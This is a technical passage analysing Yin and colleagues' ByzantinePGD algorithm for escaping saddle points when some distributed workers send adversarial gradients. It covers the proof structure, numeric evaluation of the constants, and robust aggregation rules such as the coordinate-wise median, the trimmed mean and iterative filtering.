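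For small $u$, the difference of gradients is close to $\nabla^2F(\tilde w)\,u$. Each step therefore stretches $u$ along downward-curving directions, as descent does near a saddle, and $u$ turns towards the direction of steepest downward curvature. Neon accepts the result if $F(\tilde w+u)-F(\tilde w)-\nabla F(\tilde w)^\top u$ is far enough below zero, a check that requires evaluating the loss. The algorithm that calls Neon then takes one longer step along the direction Neon found, with length proportional to $\gamma/\rho$ up to logarithmic factors. It can choose between forwards and backwards with a coin flip, because the loss still falls on average.

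*Neon2* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2017) developed a faster search from the same idea. With exact gradients, it needs about $\sqrt{L/\gamma}$ gradients per search instead of Neon's $L/\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors. It stops when $u$ grows past a set length, a distance test like the one ByzantinePGD later used.

| | Perturbed gradient descent (2017) | Neon | Neon2 with exact gradients | ByzantinePGD |
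|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of kick, up to constants and logarithms | $\varepsilon/L$ | $\gamma^2/(L\rho)$ | shorter than Neon's by a power of $d$ | $\Delta^{3/5}d^{3/10}/\sqrt\rho$ |
| After the kick | descent | search for a direction | faster search for a direction | descent with robust gradients |
| Test for success | loss | loss | distance | distance |
| Kicks per saddle | 1 | 1 | 1 | up to $Q$ |

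With the usual choice $\gamma=\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$, Neon's kick has length $\varepsilon/L$, the same as in perturbed gradient descent. Yin and colleagues list repeated kicks as a difference between their algorithm and Neon2. This is right for the exact-gradient version of Neon2, but Allen-Zhu and Li also repeat their search when gradients come from random batches. Each run succeeds with probability at least 2/3, and about $\log(1/\delta)$ runs reduce the chance of failure to $\delta$.

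Neon and Neon2 start from a very short $u$, which makes them vulnerable to Byzantine workers. The difference of two exact gradients approximates $\nabla^2F(\tilde w)\,u$ with an error of at most $\rho\|u\|^2/2$. This error shrinks faster than $u$, so a shorter $u$ gives a more accurate search, and Allen-Zhu and Li devote much of their work to showing that their procedure stays stable under such errors. But Byzantine workers can add an error as large as $2\Delta$ to the difference, however short $u$ is. If $\|u\|\le\Delta/L$, the adversary can make the server compute $\nabla F(\tilde w)$ at both points. The difference is then zero, so $u$ never changes and the search finds no downward curvature.

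This rules out the published settings when the kick is that short, but not a robust search with longer vectors. Yin and colleagues write only that it is "not immediately clear" whether such a search can be made robust, and they use plain descent instead.

### The guarantee

Theorem 3 of Yin and colleagues assumes that $F$ has an $L$-Lipschitz gradient and a $\rho$-Lipschitz Hessian, and that the aggregation rule is a $\Delta$-inexact gradient oracle with $\Delta\le1$. Let $\delta$ be the acceptable probability of failure. The step size is $1/L$, the threshold is $3\Delta$ and $r$ is as above. The other settings are

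$$R=\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}\rho^{-1/2},$$

$$T_{\rm th}=\frac{L}{384\,(\sqrt\rho+L)\,(\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}+\Delta^{3/5}d^{3/10})},$$

$$Q=2\log\frac{\rho\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{48\,L\,\delta\,(\Delta^{6/5}d^{3/5}+\Delta^{7/5}d^{7/10})} .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the output $\tilde w$ then satisfies

$$\|\nabla F(\tilde w)\|\le4\Delta,$$

$$\lambda_{\min}(\nabla^2F(\tilde w))\ge-1900\,(\sqrt\rho+L)\,\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}\log\frac{10}{\Delta},$$

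and the algorithm stops within

$$\frac{2\,(F(w_0)-F^*)\,L}{3\Delta^2}\,Q$$

iterations, where an iteration is one exchange of parameters and gradients with the workers. All the logarithms are natural.

The iteration cap follows from how much each step lowers the loss. An ordinary step lowers it by at least $3\Delta^2/(2L)$, so there can be at most $2(F(w_0)-F^*)L/(3\Delta^2)$ ordinary steps. Successful escapes lower the loss at least as fast per step, and the factor $Q$ allows for failed attempts. Apart from $Q$, the cap is of the same order as the number of iterations gradient descent needs to reach a gradient of norm $\Delta$.

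The fraction inside the logarithm in $Q$, without the $\delta$, is the largest number of saddles the run might have to escape before the loss reaches its minimum. Making $Q$ attempts at each saddle brings the total chance of failure below $\delta$.

To set these parameters, the server needs an upper bound on $\Delta$, and an underestimate can prevent the algorithm from stopping. If the server is set up with $\Delta=0.01$, it waits for an estimate with norm at most 0.03. But if the adversary can shift the gradient by 0.04, it can keep the norm at 0.04 even at a true minimum, and the server never reaches its stopping test.

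### The same algorithm with exact gradients

With different settings, ByzantinePGD also works when every gradient is exact, and Yin and colleagues cover this case in their Theorem 4. For a target gradient norm $\varepsilon$ below both $1/\rho$ and $4/(L^2\rho)$, the server uses $\varepsilon$ as its threshold, sets $r=\varepsilon$, $R=\sqrt{\varepsilon/\rho}$ and $T_{\rm th}=L/(12\rho(R+r))$, and makes one attempt per saddle. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it returns a point with gradient norm at most $\varepsilon$ and

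$$\lambda_{\min}(\nabla^2F(\tilde w))\ge-60\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{8\rho\sqrt d\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{\delta\varepsilon^2},$$

within $2L(F(w_0)-F^*)/\varepsilon^2$ iterations.

Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the guarantee for the original perturbed gradient descent, but it doesn't require loss values and, according to Yin and colleagues, has a considerably simpler proof. With adversarial errors, as in Theorem 3, the curvature tolerance grows from order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ to order $\Delta^{2/5}$, and the dimension enters as $d^{1/5}$ rather than only inside a logarithm.

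### Putting numbers into the theorem

Jin and colleagues' theorem on the original perturbed gradient descent uses an absolute constant whose value they do not give, so nobody can evaluate the theorem for a particular loss. Yin and colleagues write out every constant. For $L=\rho=F(w_0)-F^*=1$, a single parameter, and $\delta=0.01$, their formulas give the following values, with $Q$ rounded up.

| $\Delta$ | Attempts $Q$ | Steps per attempt $T_{\rm th}$ | Guaranteed lower bound on $\lambda_{\min}$ | Cap on iterations |
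|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 12 | 0.006 | −4,160 | 80,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 35 | 0.3 | −244 | $2.3\times10^{13}$ |
| $10^{-10}$ | 57 | 13 | −9.6 | $3.8\times10^{21}$ |
| $10^{-13}$ | 74 | 206 | −0.77 | $4.9\times10^{27}$ |

At $\Delta=0.01$ the number of attempts and the iteration cap look reasonable, but the number of steps allowed per attempt, $T_{\rm th}$, is only 0.006. The proof assumes for convenience that $T_{\rm th}$ is a whole number. The server first measures the distance before the iterate has moved, so if it follows the formula literally, no attempt can succeed. It then returns the first point where the estimated gradient is small enough, even if that point is a saddle.

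Rounding $T_{\rm th}$ up to 1 doesn't help. The prescribed kick has radius 0.25, which is larger than the distance $R=0.16$ that counts as an escape. Near a minimum with curvature 1, a single step takes the iterate almost all the way back to the minimum, so more than a third of the kicks would pass the distance test just by moving back.

None of this contradicts the theorem. At $\Delta=0.01$ it guarantees only that the curvature is no lower than −4,160, and a loss with $L=1$ never has curvature below −1. The bound improves on −1 only when $\Delta$ is below about $2\times10^{-13}$, where the iteration cap is about $10^{27}$. Even without Byzantine workers, an error that small would take something like $10^{25}$ data points, because the error of an average shrinks only as the inverse square root of their number.

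Other choices make little difference. Letting $\rho$ go to zero raises the limit on $\Delta$ only to about $10^{-12}$. Yin and colleagues simplify their curvature bound in the last lines of the proof, and the unsimplified version becomes informative when $\Delta$ is just below $10^{-10}$. Exact gradients help, but Theorem 4 still improves on −1 only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $2\times10^{-7}$.

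Yin and colleagues say in a footnote that they did not try to optimize the constants in Theorem 3. The mountain pass example suggests how loose those constants are. With $\Delta=0.01$ and hand-chosen settings, the algorithm escaped a saddle of curvature −0.1 with probability above 0.99, while the theorem guarantees nothing at that $\Delta$. But one quadratic saddle with known curvature is a much easier case than the whole class of losses the theorem covers, so the example cannot show what the best general constants would be.

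Ignoring logarithms, halving the downward curvature tolerated in the theorem requires a gradient error $\Delta$ about 5.7 times smaller and raises the iteration cap 32-fold, compared with 16-fold when gradients are exact. The curvature bound scales as $(\Delta\sqrt d)^{2/5}$, so it also weakens as the number of parameters $d$ grows. Going from one parameter to a million at the same $\Delta$ makes the bound about 16 times weaker, and $\Delta$ would have to be a thousand times smaller to offset this.

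## Why does the escape succeed, and where does the exponent 2/5 come from?

ByzantinePGD returns a saddle point only if every perturbation from it fails to escape. Yin and colleagues use four lemmas to show that this is unlikely. Lemma 1 covers ordinary descent. Lemmas 2 and 3 bound the chance that a perturbation lands where the adversary can keep the iterate from escaping, and Lemma 4 shows that an iterate that escapes has lowered the loss. The exponent 2/5 appears only at the end, when the lengths in these lemmas must be made compatible.

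### One step with a wrong gradient

Lemma 1 is the one-step inequality behind the threshold $3\Delta$. Write $g$ for the true gradient at $w$ and $g+\delta$ for the server's estimate, with $\|\delta\|\le\Delta$. Because the gradient is $L$-Lipschitz,

$$F(w')\le F(w)+g^\top(w'-w)+\tfrac L2\|w'-w\|^2 .$$

With step size $1/L$, the step is $w'-w=-(g+\delta)/L$. Substituting this makes the two terms containing $g^\top\delta$ cancel, which leaves

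$$F(w')\le F(w)-\frac{\|g\|^2-\|\delta\|^2}{2L}.$$

This bound depends on the length of the error but not its direction. Combined with the threshold, the bound gives the decrease of at least $3\Delta^2/(2L)$ per ordinary step.

### Two runs that cannot both be stuck

Suppose the server has stopped at a point $\tilde w$ where the loss curves downward most strongly along a unit vector $e$, with curvature $-\gamma$. The stuck region around $\tilde w$ is hard to describe directly because the adversary has many strategies and the loss is only roughly quadratic. Yin and colleagues instead compare two runs, as Jin and colleagues did for exact gradients.

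If two starting points in the ball of radius $r$ differ only along $e$, by at least $\mu$, and both are in the stuck region, then for each point the adversary has a strategy, possibly a different one, that keeps the run within distance $R$ of its start for $T_{\rm th}$ steps. With exact gradients, both runs would follow the same gradient field. Here the adversary can push the two runs in opposite directions and can return different gradients at the same parameters, so the errors in the two runs can differ by as much as $2\Delta$.

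The mountain pass with $\lambda=0.1$, $\Delta=0.01$ and step size 1 shows what this does. Let $D$ be the gap between the two runs along $w_2$. Honest gradients would multiply it by 1.1 in each step. An adversary that pushes the upper run down and the lower run up can take away 0.02 per step, so at worst

$$D\leftarrow1.1\,D-0.02 .$$

A gap of 0.2, the full width of the band, stays at 0.2, but a gap of 0.4 becomes 0.42 and keeps growing by a factor of at least 1.05 per step. In general, on a quadratic loss, a gap of $4\Delta/\gamma$ or more grows by a factor of at least $1+\eta\gamma/2$ per step, whatever the adversary does. Eventually the runs are farther apart than two stuck runs can be.

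Two things complicate the argument when the loss is not exactly quadratic. The curvature changes as the runs move, though both stay within $R+r$ of $\tilde w$, so the Hessian along the way differs from the one at $\tilde w$ by at most $\rho(R+r)$. The gap can also turn away from $e$. Yin and colleagues therefore split it into a part of length $\psi_t$ along $e$ and a perpendicular part of length $\varphi_t$, which starts at zero. They require

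$$\rho(R+r)\,\mu\ge\Delta ,$$

which keeps the effect of the adversary's errors comparable to that of the changing curvature. Under this condition, and as long as $\varphi_t\le\psi_t$,

$$\psi_{t+1}\ge\bigl(1+\eta\gamma-6\eta\rho(R+r)\bigr)\psi_t,$$

$$\varphi_{t+1}\le(1+\eta\gamma)\,\varphi_t+6\eta\rho(R+r)\,\psi_t .$$

The lemma also assumes that the downward curvature is strong enough compared with how much it can change:

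$$\gamma\ge24\,\rho(R+r)\,\log_{9/4}\frac{2(R+r)}{\mu}.$$

The subtracted term in the first inequality then cancels less than half of the growth, so $\psi_t$ grows by a factor of at least $1+\eta\gamma/2$ per step. This could fail if the perpendicular part became larger than $\psi_t$, because the changing curvature would make some of it counteract the growth along $e$. An induction rules that out by showing that $\varphi_t\le(t/T_{\rm th})\,\psi_t$, provided that $12\eta\rho(R+r)T_{\rm th}\le1$. This condition limits how long a run the argument can cover.

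The run must still be long enough for the gap to open. Starting from $\mu$, the gap has to grow by a factor of $K=2(R+r)/\mu$ to reach $2(R+r)$, and Yin and colleagues set

$$T_{\rm th}=\frac{2L}{\gamma}\,\log_{9/4}K .$$

The base 9/4 comes from the inequality $(1+x/2)^{2/x}\ge9/4$, which holds for $0<x\le1$, with $x=\eta\gamma$. After $T_{\rm th}$ steps the gap has grown by a factor of at least $K$, so the runs are at least $2(R+r)$ apart. (The published proof has $\varphi$ instead of $\psi$ in the display that gives this bound.) But the runs started at most $2r$ apart, and if both were stuck, each would have moved less than $R$, so they would be less than $2(R+r)$ apart, which is a contradiction. At least one of the starting points therefore lies outside the stuck region, and no strategy can keep an iterate that starts there stuck.

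With exact gradients, the condition $\rho(R+r)\mu\ge\Delta$ disappears, and $\mu$ can be made almost arbitrarily small because halving it adds only a constant to the logarithm. In the corresponding proof in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, lengthening the run in proportion to a parameter $\iota$ shrinks the stuck region's thickness roughly like $2^{-\iota}$, so a single short kick is almost certain to work. Under attack, $\mu$ cannot go below $\Delta/(\rho(R+r))$, however long the run is.

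### From a gap to a probability

Lemma 3 turns this gap into a probability. Cut the ball of possible kicks into lines parallel to $e$. By Lemma 2, any two stuck points on the same line are less than $\mu$ apart, so the stuck part of each line fits into an interval of length $\mu$. The intervals may sit at different heights on neighbouring lines, which is why the stuck region can be a warped slab, but its volume is at most $\mu$ times the volume of a $(d-1)$-dimensional ball of radius $r$. Dividing by the volume of the whole ball gives

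$$\Pr(\text{the kick lands in the stuck region})\le\frac{2\mu\sqrt d}{r}.$$

The factor $\sqrt d$ appears because a random kick moves only a short distance along any one direction. The bound is slightly loose, since the exact ratio of volumes is at most $\mu\sqrt d/(2r)$. It holds wherever the slab lies in the ball, and using it doesn't require knowing $e$.

Yin and colleagues set $\mu=\Delta^{3/5}d^{-1/5}\rho^{-1/2}$ and the kick length to $4\sqrt d\,\mu$, so the probability of landing in the slab is at most one half. If the run meets at most $N$ saddles and the server makes up to $Q$ attempts at each, the probability of failing to escape at least one is at most $N\,2^{-Q}$.

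### Every escape has to pay for its kick

Lemma 4 is the version of "improve or localize" that allows for gradient errors and for the kick. In a single step with a wrong gradient,

$$F(w_t)-F(w_{t+1})\ge\frac L4\|w_{t+1}-w_t\|^2-\frac{\Delta^2}{L}.$$

A long step therefore always lowers the loss, and the adversary can hide at most $\Delta^2/L$ of the decrease each time. Over a distance $R$ covered in at most $T_{\rm th}$ steps, the squared step lengths add up to at least $R^2/T_{\rm th}$. Subtracting the $4\Delta r+Lr^2/2$ by which the kick may have raised the loss gives

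$$F(\tilde w)-F(w_t)\ge\frac{LR^2}{4T_{\rm th}}-\frac{\Delta^2T_{\rm th}}{L}-4\Delta r-\frac{Lr^2}{2}.$$

The first term is the gain, and the other three reduce it. With the published settings, the gain is more than five times the other three terms combined for every $\Delta\le1$.

The cap on iterations relies on escapes lowering the loss at least as fast per step as ordinary descent. For fixed $L$ and $\rho$, an escape lowers the loss by order $\Delta^{6/5}d^{3/5}$ over order $\Delta^{-2/5}d^{-1/5}$ steps, so its average decrease per step is of order $\Delta^{8/5}d^{4/5}$. For small $\Delta$, this is much more than the $3\Delta^2/(2L)$ that Lemma 1 guarantees for an ordinary step, so the ordinary steps determine the cap, apart from the factor $Q$ for failed attempts.

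### Balancing the terms

The exponent 2/5 comes from choosing $R$ as small as these inequalities allow. Ignore constants and logarithms, and suppose that $r$ is smaller than $R$, as it is when $\Delta\sqrt d$ is small enough. Lemma 2 then works for downward curvature of about $\gamma\approx\rho R$, so a smaller $R$ means a stronger guarantee. The run takes about $T_{\rm th}\approx L/(\rho R)$ steps, which makes the gain in Lemma 4

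$$\frac{LR^2}{T_{\rm th}}\approx\rho R^3 .$$

Halving $R$ cuts this gain by a factor of eight. It also doubles the kick's length $r$, because the slab has thickness $\mu\approx\Delta/(\rho R)$ and the kick needs length $r\approx\sqrt d\,\mu\approx\sqrt d\,\Delta/(\rho R)$ to have a fair chance of missing it. The gain $\rho R^3$ has to offset each of the three opposing terms, so each term sets a lower limit on $R$.

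| Cost | Approximate size | Smallest $R$ that covers it | The same for $\Delta=10^{-5}$, $L=\rho=d=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's errors during the run, $\Delta^2T_{\rm th}/L$ | $\Delta^2/(\rho R)$ | $\Delta^{1/2}\rho^{-1/2}$ | 0.003 |
| Kick against the remaining slope, $\Delta r$ | $\sqrt d\,\Delta^2/(\rho R)$ | $d^{1/8}\Delta^{1/2}\rho^{-1/2}$ | 0.003 |
| Kick against upward curvature, $Lr^2/2$ | $L\,d\,\Delta^2/(\rho^2R^2)$ | $(L/\rho^3)^{1/5}\,d^{1/5}\Delta^{2/5}$ | 0.01 |

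If only the costs in the first two rows mattered, $R$ could be of order $\Delta^{1/2}$. The last row is stricter. Setting its cost equal to the gain gives $R^5\approx L\,d\,\Delta^2/\rho^3$, and therefore

$$\gamma\approx\rho R\approx(L\rho^2)^{1/5}\,(\Delta\sqrt d)^{2/5}.$$

The 2 in the exponent comes from squaring the kick's length, and the 5 comes from adding the exponents of $R^3$ in the gain and $R^2$ in the denominator of the cost. The dimension $d$ enters through $r^2\approx d\mu^2$, so the final bound includes the fifth root of $d$.

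This balance gives a factor of $(L\rho^2)^{1/5}$ where the theorem's bound has $\sqrt\rho+L$. The dependence on the smoothness constants is slightly better, because $(L\rho^2)^{1/5}$ is never larger than $\sqrt\rho+L$ and vanishes as the loss becomes quadratic ($\rho\to 0$). Yin and colleagues fix $R=\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}\rho^{-1/2}$ without a factor of $L$, then shorten $T_{\rm th}$ until the gain is large enough to offset the terms that oppose it.

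With exact gradients, running time sets the exponent instead. The kick can be extremely short, so the loss it adds hardly matters, but a smaller $R$ makes escapes slower. An escape gains about $\rho R^3$ in $L/(\rho R)$ steps, or $\rho^2R^4/L$ per step. To match ordinary descent, which gains about $\varepsilon^2/L$ per step, $R$ has to be about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\rho}$, which makes the curvature tolerance $\rho R\approx\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$. A server with exact gradients can reach a smaller tolerance by accepting slower escapes and running longer. Under attack, extra time does not help in this analysis, because the kick adds loss in every escape however long the server runs.

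### The exponent used to be 1/3

An earlier version of Yin and colleagues' paper used the same comparison of two runs but proved a weaker curvature tolerance, of order $\Delta^{1/3}$, when the server makes many attempts per saddle.

That version set the distance $R$ to $\sqrt{Lr/\rho}$, where $r$ is the length of the kick, so $r$ was proportional to $R^2$. The kick must have length about $\sqrt d\,\Delta/(\rho R)$, so $R^3\approx L\sqrt d\,\Delta/\rho^2$ and $R$ is of order $\Delta^{1/3}$. The later version sets $R$ and $r$ separately and requires only that the decrease in loss from the escape outweigh the increase from the kick, $Lr^2\lesssim\rho R^3$. For small $R$ this permits a longer kick, proportional to $R^{3/2}$ instead of $R^2$, which improves the exponent from 1/3 to 2/5.

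The earlier algorithm also tested for escape by asking the workers for loss values, which the server combined into an estimate with some error $\Psi$. As the amount of data grows, the bounds on $\Psi$ and $\Delta$ shrink at the same rate for the aggregation rules that Yin and colleagues study. If the two are of similar size, the server can recognize a drop of $\rho R^3$ only when it is larger than about $\Delta$, which again gives $R\approx(\Delta/\rho)^{1/3}$. An escape in the later version lowers the loss by only about $\Delta^{6/5}$, too little to show up in such an estimate. Replacing the loss test with a distance test therefore simplified the algorithm and also let it detect these smaller escapes.

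### What the proof gives away

Much of the factor 1900 in the theorem's curvature bound comes from the way Yin and colleagues choose their settings. Their $T_{\rm th}$ corresponds to

$$\gamma=768\,(\sqrt\rho+L)\bigl(\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}+\Delta^{3/5}d^{3/10}\bigr)\log_{9/4}\frac{2(R+r)}{\mu}.$$

Changing to natural logarithms turns 768 into about 947. When $\Delta\sqrt d\le1$, the second term in the bracket is no larger than the first, and replacing it by the first doubles the factor to about 1,900. (When $\Delta\sqrt d>1$, the bound is weaker than $-L$ and holds for every loss in the class.)

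The same lemmas give a much stronger guarantee with better settings. When $L=\rho=F(w_0)-F^*=d=1$ and $\Delta=10^{-6}$, the theorem guarantees only that the curvature is above −244. Suppose the server instead uses kicks of radius 0.00064, allows 12 steps and counts a distance of 0.006 as an escape. With $\mu=0.00016$, all the conditions of Lemma 2 then hold at every saddle with curvature below −0.91. Each kick from such a saddle succeeds with probability at least one half, and by Lemma 4 each escape lowers the loss by at least $5\times10^{-7}$. A guarantee of −0.91 is weak, since $L=1$ already keeps the curvature above −1, but it excludes some saddles. The published settings exclude none until $\Delta$ is below about $2\times10^{-13}$.

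Better settings bring the result closer to practical use, but it remains impractical. Reaching $\Delta=10^{-6}$ would take roughly $10^{12}$ data points instead of $10^{25}$. With 28 attempts per saddle, enough for a failure probability of 1%, the cap on iterations is still about $2\times10^{13}$.

Lemma 2 is loose by another constant factor. Its conditions together imply $\mu > 40\Delta/\gamma$, whereas the band on the mountain pass is only $2\Delta/\gamma$ wide. For $\gamma=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.01$, the lemma would need two starting points more than 4 apart, but the ball of kicks in that example is only 0.6 across. Such factors affect how small $\Delta$ must be for the theorem to be useful, but they do not change the exponent.

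The loss of accuracy in the exponent comes from how Lemma 4 accounts for the kick. In the mountain-pass run, with $r=0.3$, $R=1$ and 60 steps, the right-hand side of the lemma is

$$0.004-0.006-0.012-0.045=-0.059 .$$

Lemma 4 thus allows the loss to end up 0.059 higher than at the saddle, although every successful attempt in that example lowers it by more than 0.05. Most of the discrepancy comes from the last term, 0.045, which accounts for the full increase in loss along $w_1$. In the actual run, the first descent step brings $w_1$ back to within 0.01 of zero and reverses nearly all of this increase, but the lemma has no separate term for that reversal.

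A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. On an exactly quadratic loss, descent quickly undoes a kick along directions that curve steeply upwards. After $L/\gamma$ steps, the remaining increase in loss comes mainly from directions with upward curvature of about $\gamma$ or less, so it is about $\gamma r^2$ instead of $Lr^2$. Replacing $L$ by $\gamma\approx\rho R$ in the last row of the table gives $R\approx d^{1/4}\Delta^{1/2}\rho^{-1/2}$. The exponent would then be 1/2, the best that any method with only inexact gradients can achieve. The calculation doesn't carry over directly to losses whose curvature changes during descent, because an adversary might use the change to slow the recovery. Yin and colleagues write that they don't know whether their exponent is optimal.

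## How accurately can the server estimate the gradient?

ByzantinePGD's guarantee weakens as $\Delta$, the largest error in the server's gradient estimate, grows. Yin and colleagues calculate $\Delta$ for three aggregation rules: the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and iterative filtering. The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, which works well when there are few parameters. Filtering uses whole gradient vectors, and its guarantee is much better when there are many parameters.

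### With one parameter

Suppose the model has one parameter, and the gradient at a single data point has standard deviation $\sigma$. An honest worker sends the server the average of $n$ such gradients, which typically differs from the true gradient by about $s=\sigma/\sqrt n$.

Byzantine workers push the median up as far as possible by sending very large values. If they make up 10% of the workers, the median of all the messages moves from the 50th to the 56th percentile of the honest ones. For normally distributed messages, that is $0.14\sigma/\sqrt n$ above the true gradient, or 0.0014 when $\sigma=1$ and $n=10{,}000$. For a small Byzantine fraction $\alpha$, the shift is proportional to $\alpha/\sqrt n$. Random variation between workers adds an error of order $1/\sqrt{nm}$.

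No other rule can guarantee a smaller shift. Suppose that the true gradient is either 0 or $0.28s$. The honest messages in the two cases overlap so much that an adversary controlling 10% of the workers can make the full set of messages follow the same distribution in both. The server then cannot tell the cases apart, even with infinitely many workers, and must be off by at least $0.14s$ in one of them. In 2018, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound of this kind for $d$ parameters. When the task is to estimate the mean of Gaussian data, every algorithm has a constant probability of an error of order at least

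$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{nm}} .$$

The bound also applies to training. For the loss $\tfrac12\|w-z\|^2$, the population gradient at $w$ is $w$ minus the mean of the data, so an algorithm that cannot estimate the mean to within a given error cannot find a point where the gradient norm is below that error.

The median has another error that extra workers do not reduce. If the gradients are skewed, the median of the workers' averages differs from the mean. For example, the average of $n$ draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 has a median of about $1-1/(3n)$. This adds a term of order $1/n$, which matters when each worker is a phone with little data. With $n=10$ data points on each of $m=10{,}000$ workers and a fraction $\alpha=0.01$ of the workers Byzantine, the terms $\alpha/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt{nm}$ are both about 0.003, but $1/n$ is 0.1.

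The trimmed mean avoids this term. In each coordinate, the server discards the largest and smallest values, a fraction $\beta$ at each end, and averages the rest. Its error in the phone example is about 0.006, ignoring constants. But the server has to know an upper bound on $\alpha$, because $\beta$ must be at least that large. The gradients must also be sub-exponential, meaning large values become exponentially rare. The median requires only bounded skewness, and the server doesn't have to know $\alpha$ to use it.

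### Finding the direction of excess spread

With many parameters, small shifts in each coordinate add up. Suppose there are 100 parameters, 90 honest workers and 10 Byzantine ones. The honest messages have standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate, so they typically lie about $10s$ from the true gradient. If each Byzantine worker sends the true gradient plus $s$ in every coordinate, its message is also $10s$ away, and none of its coordinates looks unusual. Yet these messages shift the coordinate-wise median by $0.14s$ in each of the 100 coordinates, a distance of $1.4s$. Plain averaging is off by only $1.0s$ here, although larger Byzantine messages could move the average any distance.

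What gives the Byzantine workers away is that they all err in the same direction. Along that direction the honest messages have variance $s^2$, but the ten Byzantine messages raise the overall variance to about $10s^2$. Iterative filtering looks for this excess:

1. The server finds the direction in which the messages vary most.
2. If the variance there is no larger than honest workers could produce, it stops and returns the average of the remaining messages.
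3. Otherwise, it scores each message by its squared distance from the centre along that direction, lowers the weights of high-scoring messages and goes back to step 1.

The version that Yin and colleagues use finds the direction by solving a convex optimization problem and drops a message once its weight falls to one half. The server has to repeat the search because the Byzantine workers may have split up and pushed in several directions.

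To avoid being filtered out, Byzantine workers have to keep the variance low. If they all send gradients at distance $t$ from the honest mean in the same direction, they add about $\alpha t^2$ to the variance and shift the average by $\alpha t$. If the filter tolerates an extra variance of about $s^2$, then $t$ can be at most about $s/\sqrt\alpha$, and the shift is at most about $\sqrt\alpha\,s$. For $\alpha=0.1$ that is $0.32s$, and it does not grow with the number of parameters. However, with only 90 honest workers in 100 dimensions, chance alone produces a variance of about $4s^2$ in some direction, so a real threshold has to be higher. The theorem for filtering requires $\alpha\le1/4$ and sub-Gaussian gradients, whose large values are at least as rare as those of a normal distribution. The server also needs a suitable estimate of the spread of honest gradients to set the threshold.

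The median and the trimmed mean take time roughly proportional to $md$. According to *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025), standard filtering takes at least $md^2$, which is too slow for a model with a billion parameters. (When there are far fewer workers than parameters, the server can find the direction of largest variance from the $m\times m$ table of inner products between messages, in time proportional to $m^2d$.) The paper's filter, RandEigen, projects each vector onto a number of random directions proportional to $\log d$, looks for excess spread among the projections, and then averages the original vectors of the workers that remain. It ran about 15 times faster than standard filtering with 1,000 parameters and over 300 times faster with more than 8,000. It also doesn't need an estimate of the honest spread, because it stops when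 the largest variance stops changing.

RandEigen's proven error bound is much weaker than the $\sqrt\alpha\,s$ above. The theorem behind its stopping rule covers $\alpha\le1/12$ and bounds the expected error by $\sqrt{20}\,(2/\alpha+2)$ times the honest spread. This factor is at least 116 and grows as the fraction $\alpha$ of Byzantine workers falls.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) describes another filter that works without an estimate of how much the honest gradients vary. It repeatedly lowers the gradients' weights and returns the weighted average from the round where the largest variance in any direction was smallest. It works as long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also uses random projection to save time, for rules that compare distances between vectors, such as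 Krum. This multiplies the rule's error floor by $(1+u)/(1-u)$ for a chosen $u$ between 0 and 1, which is about 1.2 when $u=0.1$.

### One bound for every parameter value

The calculations so far apply at one fixed $w$, but an inexact gradient oracle has to be accurate at every $w$ at once, because workers reuse their data and the adversary adapts to it. A bound that holds with 99% probability at each $w$ is not enough, since descent may reach a point where the honest workers' sample misrepresents the gradient.

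Yin and colleagues begin by limiting the region that training can reach. Their Proposition 2 shows that all the iterates of ByzantinePGD stay within $D/2$ of the starting point, where $D$ is of order $(F(w_0)-F^*)/\Delta$. The argument is "improve or localize" applied to the whole run. Leaving aside failed attempts and the kicks themselves, the run has at most $T=2L(F(w_0)-F^*)/(3\Delta^2)$ steps, and their total displacement is at most about

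$$2\sqrt{\frac{T\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{L}}+\frac{2\Delta T}{L} .$$

Both terms are of order $(F(w_0)-F^*)/\Delta$. The random kicks add no more than that when $\Delta$ is small.

The proof then covers this region with a net, a finite set of points such that every $w$ in the region is within a small distance $\delta_0$ of one of them. About $(1+D/\delta_0)^d$ points are enough. If the bound fails at each net point with probability at most $p$ divided by the number of points, it holds at all of them with probability at least $1-p$. Because the gradients of the individual losses are $L$-Lipschitz, moving from a net point to a nearby $w$ adds at most $2L\delta_0$ to the error.

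The net is enormous, but it costs surprisingly little accuracy. At a single $w$, the average of honest gradients is off by at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,\zeta}{\sqrt{nm}}\sqrt{d\log6+\log\frac1p}$$

with probability $1-p$, where $\zeta$ is the sub-Gaussian constant. The number of net points enters only through the logarithm. For $d=100$, $nm=10^6$, $D=500$, $L=1$ and $\delta_0=10^{-6}$, the net has about $10^{870}$ points. Covering all of them with $p=0.01$ makes the bound only about 3.5 times larger than at a single point.

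For filtering, the error at a single point already grows like $\sqrt d$, so the net adds only a logarithmic factor. The net increases the error bounds of the coordinate-wise rules more. At a fixed $w$, the random error of the median in one coordinate does not depend on $d$, but the net multiplies the bound for each coordinate by $\sqrt d$. Combining the $d$ coordinates contributes another factor of $\sqrt d$, which is why the median's bound contains $d/\sqrt{nm}$. The trimmed mean can be as far off as the most extreme values it keeps, and the bound on those values also grows by a factor of $\sqrt d$ over the net, so its adversarial term becomes $\alpha d/\sqrt n$.

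Because $D$ appears only inside a logarithm, the size of the region hardly matters as long as the spread of the gradients is bounded over the whole region. This condition is restrictive. In a linear regression example from 2018, Yin and colleagues calculate that the gradient's variance is $(d-1)\|w-w^*\|^2+d\sigma^2$, where $w^*$ is the solution and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Far from the solution, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance, so it can become large in a region of diameter $1/\Delta$.

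### Comparing the rules

The table gives the resulting orders of $\Delta$, and their values for $\alpha=0.1$, $m=100$ and $n=10{,}000$ without constants and logarithms.

| Rule | Order of $\Delta$ | $d=1$ | $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
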